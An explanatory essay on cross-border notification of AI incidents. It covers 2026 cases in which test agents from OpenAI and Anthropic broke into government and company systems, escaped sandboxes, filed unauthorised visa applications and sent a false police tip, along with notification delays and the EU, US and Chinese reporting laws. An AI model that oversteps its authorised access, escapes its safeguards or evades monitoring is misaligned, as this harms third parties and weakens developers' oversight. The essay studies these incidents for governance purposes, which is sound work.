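# Cross-border notification when one AI model family misbehaves in many countries

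## Who has to warn whom when a shared model fails

Cross-border notification of AI incidents means warning companies and governments in other countries that an AI model has caused harm, or nearly has, so they can act before the same thing happens to them. Computer security teams have shared similar warnings about flaws in shared software for decades. Notification is harder with AI because often only the company that trained a model can tell that the model caused a particular harm.

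A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. The developer is the company that trains the model and holds its weights and usage logs; EU law calls it the provider. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work, such as a bank with a customer chatbot. A model family is everything that comes from the same base model: later versions, fine-tuned copies (trained further for a narrower job) and products that call the model over the internet.

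### One set of weights, many countries

The most capable general-purpose models come mostly from the United States and China, but people use them nearly everywhere. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out that training establishes a model's capabilities, and every system built on the model inherits them. Because one model serves many purposes, no single application shows everything it can do. A booking assistant in Brazil and a tax helpline in Poland may share no customers or regulator, but if both use the same model, they can fail in the same way. Engineers call a single fault behind several seemingly independent failures a common cause.

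A single fault in ordinary software can also cause failures in many countries. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* gives the example of July 2024, when a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. That failure was obvious because the machines stopped working. A fault in a language model may stay hidden until a request triggers it, so different countries can encounter it weeks apart and mistake it for a local problem.

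The closest AI case so far involves Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* recounts how, in December 2025, it began generating thousands of sexualised images of people without their consent. Indonesia banned the chatbot, Britain's media regulator Ofcom demanded answers, and California's attorney general invoked state law. Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* calls the result a patchwork, since none of them could act for the others. In this case the pictures were public and everyone knew which model had made them, neither of which is true of most faults.

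Some failures affect only one deployer. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, consists of a model plus software that gives it tools and permissions. If a deployer has given its agent a password it shouldn't have, other users of the same model may be safe, and an international alarm would waste their time. Someone has to determine whether the fault lies in the model's weights, in safeguards that the developer runs for all its customers, or in one deployer's set-up, and that requires evidence from more than one place.

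### Who holds which evidence

A model's developer holds most of the evidence about how it behaves. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were examining tens of thousands of events in which models had taken steps that an outside evaluator would find problematic. Many of these events were not yet public. Schwab and colleagues cite 362 incidents for all of 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public register. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the companies' total includes tests designed to provoke bad behaviour and most of the events had caused no known harm outside the laboratory. Even so, the difference suggests that outsiders can see little of the record.

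*The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI agents, treats deployers as a source of evidence separate from the developer because they see how a system performs in practice, and their records may reveal failures that nobody anticipated in evaluation. But a deployer sees only its own service, so it cannot tell whether a strange result is isolated or one of hundreds across other services.

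The people harmed may have even less information, because they may not be customers. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that someone had broken into its systems, but did not say who. Five days later OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement with Hugging Face that the intruder was a model it had been testing, according to Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. Hugging Face had evidence of the break-in, but OpenAI held the records that explained it.

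Governments mostly have to ask developers for information about a failure. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered other companies' systems during testing, the office of US Rep. Casar wrote to ask when the company had learned of the incidents, when it had stopped the activity and when it had first contacted the companies affected. After Anthropic replied, the office wrote again to repeat an unanswered question about whether anyone at Anthropic or at Irregular, a security firm involved in the tests, had noticed unexpected network traffic, and who was supposed to be reading the logs. The developer's share of the evidence can therefore be spread among its contractors.

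The UK AI Security Institute is a partial exception because it runs its own tests of advanced models. Schwab and colleagues note that it recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people across ten evaluation runs. A government body therefore had the logs of those cases, but they came from its own experiments and would not show how the same models behave for a company's paying customers. The position is weaker elsewhere, because almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues examined lacks the power to act on what it finds.

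*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposes a system in which developers and users both report what went wrong and a government body combines the reports. Medicine and transport have such systems. Doing this for a model family is difficult because its users are in many countries and its developer is in only one.

### Incidents, near misses and control incidents

People who report AI failures do not yet share a vocabulary, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes gaps between how existing frameworks define, monitor and report them. These differences matter because a company's label for an event tends to determine whom it notifies.

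"Incident" is the widest term. At a May 2026 workshop of the US standards institute NIST, Raunak and Cihon (2026) offered a working definition in *AI Incident Management*: an AI-induced incident is one in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. Grok's images are an example.

A cyber incident is an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system. A thief who copies a model's weights causes a cyber incident in which the AI system is the target.

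A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed action that compromises the limits its operator set, according to *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary US guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. An event can count even if it harms nobody outside the company. Hoefer (2026) gives an example in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic had told a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used that instead, filing twenty incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. It did not break into any system, and the department processed none of the applications.

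An event can be both a control incident and a cyber incident. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* covers one such case, in which the models' uninstructed actions were also intrusions. But if an agent obeys commands that an attacker has hidden in a web page, NIST, NSA and CISA do not treat the agent's behaviour as the primary cause of a control incident, because the attacker instructed it. These two kinds of case may look identical to the owner of a damaged server, who does not have the agent's records needed to tell them apart.

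A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Suppose an agent tries to leave its sandbox, the sealed environment in which a company tests it, and a network filter stops it. No one is hurt, but the attempt matters to every other organisation that runs the same model behind a weaker filter. It is unclear how many such events deserve a warning. In published tests of its Opus 5.5 model, which Mills cites, Anthropic found escape attempts in 1.5% of runs, but the testers had set tasks that the model could not solve without escaping. Forwarding every one of those attempts to foreign governments would not help anyone.

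### Warning, publishing and investigating

A notification warns a named recipient so that they can act. Public disclosure tells everyone, including people who might exploit the flaw, and it may leave out what the affected party needs. In an investigation, a regulator demands records to establish what happened and who is accountable. One event can lead to all three, at different times and with different information.

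*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that, in the visa case, Anthropic told the State Department on Thursday 8 October and the White House's AI task force the next day. Late that Friday, Anthropic published a report on several incidents but gave no details of the other government agencies involved. An agency relying on that report could not have learned that its own website was affected.

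*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes between the continuing exchange of safety knowledge, the formal report that a specific event triggers, and the work of containing the damage. The Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, worries that companies will share less if a friendly exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. This view suits the industry, but the concern is reasonable, because an engineer who wants to alert a rival's engineer to a problem should not need a lawyer's permission first. Warnings to victims have no clear place in this division. A hacked company is neither a regulator nor a research partner, and it may need to be warned before either of them.

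### Four routes for a warning

A developer can tell its home government. This was simple in the visa case because the government was also the affected party. The task force later declared that notification "is not optional", but Curi and colleagues noted that it had not said what would happen to a company that failed to notify. A home government can compel answers from the developer and may have contacts abroad, but it also has commercial or strategic reasons not to pass everything on.

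A developer can write directly to the affected country, as OpenAI did when it emailed an Australian agency about an agent's breach of a Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in parliament. This route has the fewest steps, but it depends on the developer knowing which countries are affected and whom to write to in each, and often on the developer's goodwill. Schwab and colleagues observe that these countries must govern models built by companies they cannot license or tax, and that only 22% of the provisions in their survey are binding law. Where reporting duties exist, they usually fall on deployers and other firms that the state already supervised for other reasons.

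Governments can warn one another. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found that regulators are starting to require incident reports, but that there are no operational criteria for deciding when an incident needs more than a national response. A companion post by Gomez and Machado, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, adds that a trigger for escalation is useless unless the people meant to apply it have the data to tell whether it has been met. A government that has heard only from its own deployers may not know there is anything to escalate. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists incident reporting and cross-border exercises among the relatively weak areas of preparedness.

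Finally, companies can warn each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. By May 2026 six companies were taking part in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which makes Grok, was not. Developers and their customers can also warn each other. *The Law of Stop* quotes Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, which has deployers inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. That order makes sense if the provider is the one able to fix the fault, but it also means the regulator learns of the problem after the company it may need to investigate.

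Older institutions already handle warnings of this kind. A computer emergency response team (CERT, or CSIRT) receives reports of security incidents, warns those affected and coordinates the response. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of first telling whoever can fix a flaw, then publishing it after an agreed time. The reporting form described in Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* is one way outsiders can report flaws. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, though some have other names, such as the UK AI Security Institute. None of these handles the whole process. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

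### Where the time goes

On any of these routes a warning can lose time at five points.

| Delay | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | the model acts | someone notices and connects the event with the model |
| Internal review | someone makes that connection | the organisation decides that others must know |
| Sending | the organisation decides | the warning arrives at the recipient |
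| Routing at the recipient | the warning arrives | a person able to act on it has read it |
| Action | that person has read it | the recipient has closed the gap or contained the harm |

Detection can take far longer than review and sending. Hoefer describes another Anthropic case, in which in July 2026 a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The company took about two months to detect this, in late September, and no more than a couple of weeks to review it and tell the police, in early October. A strict deadline for sending would have saved the police a few days at most, while better monitoring of the test could have saved them the two months.

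The party that notices an incident may not be the one that identifies its source. Hugging Face noticed an intrusion before it could publicly name the source. A victim in that position needs a way to ask the developer whether one of its models was responsible, so NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies that train or test agents to set up channels for receiving reports from third parties.

A company has the most reason to hesitate during internal review, because it wants to be sure of the cause. The Frontier Model Forum argues that deadlines that assume a finished analysis produce premature and unreliable reports. But a first warning does not need a finished analysis. "Our agent was on your server on this date" is enough for the recipient to start investigating.

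The recipient controls how a warning is routed and acted on, and even a sender who reports promptly can do little about either. The Forum's brief warns that information may not reach those who need it when nobody is assigned to receive it, and that a mechanism for taking in reports does not by itself create the capacity to act on them. Relaying a warning through several offices adds further delay. If a developer tells its home government, which tells a foreign ministry, which tells a hospital regulator, each office has to review, send and route the warning before anyone at a hospital can switch the system off.

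## How notification went in the incidents of 2026

The best-documented warning of 2026 is the one OpenAI sent to Australia. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, Australia's minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at the request of a senator, Fatima Payman. Information Age built a timeline from them. The other main record is OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), a 28 September post with the company's apology and its own account of events. Together, these sources date nearly every stage of the warning, which the public record doesn't allow for the year's other cases.

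### The Medicare statistics portal

In June OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. The model ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and the company gave it research questions to answer from published statistics. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's description of the question that caused the trouble, which was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

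The agent first tried the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and failed to reach its non-public data. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website, run by the agency Services Australia, with figures on the country's national health insurance. It broke in between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian Eastern time on Friday 19 June and took both public and non-public data. Accounts of the case differ by a day because it was still 18 June in the United States.

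The harm seems to have been small. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) describes the portal's contents as non-sensitive figures on matters such as spending. In the transcript, Anthony Albanese said investigators had seen no sign of a wider compromise of the agency's network. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), since the agent had reached aggregate statistics but no medical records.

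Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the Medicare intrusion when it happened. After its agents' breach of Hugging Face became public in July, OpenAI began searching old training and evaluation activity for other victims, and this search uncovered the intrusion. The search involved "billions" of runs, according to the tabled documents. By Wednesday 12 August, OpenAI's security team had an internal record of the intrusion.

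The team emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, Australian time. It wrote that an OpenAI model had got into the system without an account or password, read parts of internal files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. It had found no evidence that the model had read patient records, personal information or credentials. It offered to brief the agency's security staff and supply evidence.

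This warning was fairly informative, but OpenAI sent it to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public, and called the matter a "security vulnerability". Most people who write to such an address are reporting a weakness they want fixed. OpenAI was also reporting that its own model had already used the weakness, which someone skimming the inbox could easily have missed.

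Services Australia's cybersecurity team checks that inbox once a day. It got to the email at 2.12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, thirty-five and a half hours after it arrived. Because the email had waited well over a day, Thursday's check apparently missed it. On Monday the team began verifying whether the weakness was real, and the agency's chief information security officer gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up". Staff were already strengthening the system's defences. They confirmed the weakness on Tuesday 15 September.

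Services Australia also has a 24-hour security operations centre, whose analysts continued the investigation through Monday night. If OpenAI had initially sent its warning there, someone might have read it by early Thursday morning.

The rest of the government found out more slowly. By 19 September, nine days after the email, the news had reached the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an unsigned blog post that collects press reports, gives two more dates, taken from the Guardian. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. If those dates are right, OpenAI's offer of a briefing went unused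 for twelve days.

Messages from government staff show that by then they were worried instead about whether OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. Albanese announced it in New York on the night of 23 September (24 September in Australia), two weeks after the email and more than three months after the intrusion.

### Where the 93 days went

The dates roughly break down the time between the intrusion and 19 September, by which time the news had reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

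| Stage | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | the agent gets in, 18 June (US date) | OpenAI has an internal record, 12 August | about 55 |
| Internal review and sending | internal record, 12 August | email to Services Australia, 10 September | 29 |
| Inside the government | email, 10 September | prime minister's office, cyber coordinator and AI Safety Institute know, 19 September | 9 |

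The total is about 93 days, or 92 counting from the Australian date. The boundary between the first two rows is uncertain because the documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August. Someone at the company may have found it earlier, in which case detection took less than 55 days and the company held the finding for more than 29.

Detection took almost three-fifths of the time, but the intrusion was not especially hard to spot. OpenAI had the records all along, and once it started looking some time after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, it needed less than four weeks to find this case among billions of runs. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged staff for urgent review. If so, most of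 the 55 days passed because OpenAI was running agents on the live internet without adequate monitoring. Outsiders can't test OpenAI's claim, because neither the company nor the Australian government had released the agent's logs when Bot Mutiny wrote in early October.

The 29-day delay was entirely within OpenAI's control, because it knew which server its model had entered and which agency ran that server, and it needed nobody's permission to write to the agency.

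A faster warning could have shortened the time in which someone with worse intentions might find the same weakness, though it could not have undone the access. The weakness was there on 19 June, and Services Australia was working on it by 14 September, 87 days later. Sending the warning on the day of the internal record would have cut that time by about a third.

The nine days inside the government mattered less for the portal, which technical staff had started working on within four days of the email, than for everyone else. Services Australia could fix its own website, but it could not find out whether the agent had visited other agencies or countries. The Australian Signals Directorate, which helped investigate which other government systems were affected, learned of the incident on 15 September, five days after the email. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute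 learned of it up to four days later.

### OpenAI's reason and Australia's objection

OpenAI says it wanted to give Australia a full account and needed time to investigate. This reason has some merit. An early report can be wrong about what an intruder took, and a government that has announced one version in public will be reluctant to correct it. A company may also fear that its first email, written before it knows all the facts, will turn up later in a lawsuit or a parliamentary document, as OpenAI's did.

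But the wait did not produce a reliable account. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, OpenAI's public post listed credentials among what the model had retrieved, along with internal files and aggregate statistics. Perhaps "credentials" means different things in the two texts. If not, the email was still wrong after four weeks of private investigation, and on the point a security team most needs to know, because it has to change exposed passwords and keys immediately. An email on 12 August might have contained the same error, but Services Australia could have started checking its own server a month earlier.

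In the post, OpenAI accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner and sent updates as it learned more. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information." Kwon said the company would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated.

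Albanese told reporters that he had complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and about the way the company had finally got in touch, which he called "unacceptable" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Marles played down the harm but told reporters that the delay was "utterly unacceptable".

The complaint about the inbox is fair, but Services Australia shares the blame, because it had published the address for security reports and then took a day and a half to read one. A maintained list of emergency contacts would have helped both sides. Still, OpenAI had better ways to reach the government than a member of the public would. According to the Guardian, as Bot Mutiny relays it, Marles met Altman earlier in September while acting as prime minister, and Marles said that Altman did not mention the incident. It is unclear whether Altman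 knew of it by then. If he didn't, OpenAI had also failed to pass the news up internally.

The Medicare portal was also only one of four Australian systems. OpenAI's review had identified activity at all of them by mid-August, but the company spread its notices over two weeks:

- It wrote to Services Australia and to the health department of the state of Victoria on 10 September. At the health department, its agents had found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and details of how the reporting system was set up.
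- It told the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research on 18 September. There a model had used a public crime map and received internal configuration details and logs as well as statistics.
- It told the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day the country learned of the Medicare breach.

OpenAI's reason for notifying the institute last was that the activity had not met its threshold for disclosure. The agents had retrieved statistics that appeared to be public. They had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls, which makes the episode a near miss in the sense used earlier. The institute would presumably have liked to know that its controls had been attacked and had held. Bot Mutiny points out that the post does not state the thresholds, so other organisations cannot tell which attempts against them OpenAI would tell them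 about.

Writing to each agency separately also obscured the connection between the incidents. The four agencies belong to a federal government and two state governments, and a notice about one server gave its recipient no reason to think that the same AI had accessed three other Australian systems. Only OpenAI could see all four. One message to a national cyber body, sent alongside the notices to the owners, would have made the connection clear.

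It is unclear how serious the Medicare access was. The Record, a cybersecurity news service, examined archived versions of the portal and suggested that the site may have allowed guests to do much of what the agent did. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the outlet it was "still unclear if what's happened would constitute a hack". That analysis doesn't settle the matter, because it came before OpenAI's post, which says that the model ran commands and retrieved credentials. The answer hardly matters for notification, since a server's owner has to learn of an unexpected visit before working out whether it was a break-in.

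Relations improved once the case was public. In Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), Albanese says the company has been very constructive and open since the disclosure. His government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether the breach was illegal and whether current law is adequate. The government now has more reason to introduce the AI safety legislation it wants for 2027. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, but that does not settle whether the law already required OpenAI to report this one.

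### Hugging Face noticed first

In the Hugging Face case, the victim gave the first warning. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that the intruder was its own model. That delay is much shorter than Australia's 84 days, but it is counted from an announcement that Hugging Face could make only because it had detected the intrusion itself. A company that hosts AI models probably monitors its servers more closely than a benefits agency monitors a statistics page.

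Without that announcement, Australia might have waited much longer. OpenAI began reviewing old runs in response to Hugging Face, and found the four Australian systems during that review. The warning to Services Australia therefore depended on an American company's security monitoring. Nobody had planned this route, and it would have failed if Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it.

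More notices may follow. Kwon told the inquiry that the review now goes back to November 2025. Smalley and Greig mention that OpenAI agents tried and failed to break into the US Education Department's website in the summer. They also mention a second case that summer, in which OpenAI agents copied publicly available data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, without their trainers' authorisation.

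Outsiders had found some of this activity too. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that groups of agents it linked to OpenAI had probed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two American websites in May and June. The lab also found rudimentary hacking attempts by AI agents against Library and Archives Canada, where officials saw no sign of a compromise. Bot Mutiny notes that when The Record asked OpenAI about the findings, the company said much of what Transluce had found overlapped with cases in its own review. Transluce was a useful check on OpenAI because it could find traces of the company's agents on websites in different countries, but only OpenAI could confirm whose agents they were.

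### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, appeared at the same Sydney inquiry as Kwon. He said Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". The company's own cases from 2026 partly test that claim.

In July Anthropic disclosed that its agents had got into the systems of at least three organisations. It had not publicly named them when Smalley and Greig wrote in late September. There are good reasons to keep victims' names out of the news, but a foreign cyber agency that reads such an announcement cannot tell whether any of the organisations is in its own country. Unless the victim contacts the agency, it has to ask Anthropic.

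On Thursday 8 October, two days after Orr's testimony, Anthropic told the US State Department about the twenty visa applications that its model had filed in May and August. This was more than four months after the May filings and 38 to 68 days after the August ones, depending on the filing date. Orr's "days" presumably run from when the company discovers a problem, and the accounts that give the filing dates do not include the date Anthropic discovered this one. A developer can report within days of discovery, as promised, and still send its warning months after the event.

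Anthropic took around two months to discover that an agent had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, about as long as the 55 days OpenAI took to discover what its agent had done. Anthropic then warned the police within about two weeks, while OpenAI took 29 days to give notice. Two cases are too few to generalise from.

The police had no software to repair or passwords to change, so one sentence would have been enough for them. A detective might have followed up the tip during any time Anthropic spent on a fuller explanation.

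The table below sets these cases side by side. All of the Australian intrusions took place in June.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Whom the developer told | Time since the event | Time since the developer found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | Services Australia | 84 days | at least 29 days |
| Victorian health department | OpenAI, same review | the department | about 3 months | about 4 weeks |
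| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | OpenAI, same review | the bureau | about 3 months | about 5 weeks |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | OpenAI, same review | the institute | about 3 months | about 6 weeks |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | the public, in a joint statement with Hugging Face | 5 days after the victim's own announcement | unclear |
| Visa applications | Anthropic | State Department, then the White House task force | 5 to 10 weeks after the last filings | unclear |
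| False tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic | the police | more than 2 months | 2 weeks at most |

All the recipients in the table except Hugging Face depended on the developer to search its own records and then notify them. They could not have hurried the process, because they did not know there was anything to ask about.

### Grok, where nobody needed a warning

Grok's sexualised images raised none of these difficulties, because they were publicly visible on the social network X. Regulators did not have to wait for xAI to search its logs, and nobody had to work out whom to notify. The case still did not produce a joint international response, which suggests that late or misdirected warnings are not the only obstacle to one.

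Governments acted separately, within weeks of the first images. On 2 January 2026 India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the images. Britain's Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents, and on 26 January it started formal proceedings. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same a day later. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January.

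The first and last of these steps were 24 days apart because the governments' laws differed, although they all had much the same evidence from the start. Indonesia and Malaysia could order a service blocked and did so almost at once. Ofcom had to use the Online Safety Act, which puts duties on platforms, so it investigated X and how X had assessed the risk to its users. California relied on state law. Each authority put its own questions to the company, which dealt with each of them separately.

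On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on its network to paying subscribers, which several governments thought did nothing to address the problem. On 14 January, it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and would block the generation of such images where they are illegal. The block would make part of a user's protection depend on the law of the country the user was in.

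Malaysia and Indonesia also lifted their blocks separately, each after obtaining its own assurances from the company. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February. Between those dates, after Malaysia had accepted the fix, the European Commission began investigating whether the company had broken the law.

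## When a developer must report an incident

It is not clear that any law required OpenAI to write to Services Australia. The European Union, California and China require AI developers to report some incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027. The White House has also demanded reports, but no statute backs the demand. The rules differ on which events count and how quickly developers must report them. Under nearly all of them, developers report to the authorities of the jurisdiction that made the rule, wherever the harm occurred.

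### The EU duty

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act applies to developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of part of the EU's code of practice for these models, the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

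These companies must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. They must also tell national authorities "as appropriate", which leaves room for interpretation.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its result. A malfunction of an AI system counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

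- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) observes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised it for this. The list does not include computer break-ins as such, or alarming model behaviour that does no damage, so a near miss alone does not require an incident report.

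A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information or refusing to take corrective measures. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026.

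Article 73 separately covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category including some products used in hiring and medicine. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, the company that provides such a system will report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority rather than to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns. But one faulty model could be used in products from several companies in several EU countries. Each company would then report to its own national authority, while the model's developer would report to the AI Office.

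### Deadlines by kind of harm

"Without undue delay" is not a number. The numbers come from the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out its limits for a first report:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
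| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the removal of a model's weights from secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Developers have twice as long to report a death as they do to report a cyberattack. This is probably because an attack can spread while the developer is still writing its report, and because it can take longer to establish whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death.

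The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion is enough, so a company can't delay the start by waiting for proof. But if a company hasn't looked at its logs, the period hasn't started. The Code includes commitments meant to address this gap. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks and grades companies' safety practices, signatories commit to watching news reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of trouble, and to giving users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems.

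The first report must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the available evidence. It must also cover the developer's response and its recommendations to the authorities. If the developer doesn't yet know something, it notes the gap and sends the report anyway. OpenAI explained its delay in the Medicare case by saying that it wanted to give a full account, which would not be an excuse under the Code. The root cause analysis can come later, along with any related patterns the developer has found, including data on near misses. An incident report therefore covers near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident.

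After the first report, the developer sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), "resolved" means the developer has taken measures to rectify the harm where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related risks. The developer must keep its records for at least five years.

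The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. The template follows the Code's list of contents, but act legal notes that it has no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. An official who receives several reports about one model will have to work out from the text which stage each report belongs to.

OpenAI has signed the whole Code. A developer that has not signed must still report incidents "without undue delay", but it can argue about what that phrase means.

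### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a report when a "critical safety incident" occurs. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
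- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

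New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the beginning of 2027 and shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. New York will receive reports through a new office in its Department of Financial Services, and can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws use essentially the same definition of an incident as California's, as Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script*, so they cover much the same rare events.

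Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met this definition. One of their examples is Google's Gemini, which hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A 72-hour reporting limit would not have made Google disclose the incident sooner if the incident did not meet the definition.

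The fourth category of incident in SB 53 is the only one that doesn't require injury or large-scale damage, and it comes closest to what agents did in 2026. An agent that hides its activity from the company's monitors might qualify. Someone would still have to show that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the company, which judges this first, has little reason to decide that it did.

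### China and Australia

China's reporting duties mostly concern illegal content. Article 14 of its 2023 measures on generative AI requires a company that finds its service producing unlawful material to promptly stop the output, retrain or adjust the model, and report to the authorities. It must also report users who misuse the service. Separate rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other AI-generated media, require a "timely" report to the Cyberspace Administration of China and other departments. Neither sets a deadline in hours or days. Under the 2023 measures, the authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service.

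The Future of Life Institute describes Article 14 as a system for reporting to the government that is not directly tied to catastrophic events. The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a Chinese developer's unreleased agent broke into a foreign server during a private test, neither set of rules would clearly require a report.

Australia's government wants AI safety legislation for 2027. If it includes a reporting duty, the drafters will have to decide whether the duty depends on serious harm, as in the EU, or also covers an agent entering a system without permission. A serious-harm test might have excluded the Medicare case, where the harm seems to have been small.

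### The US federal layer

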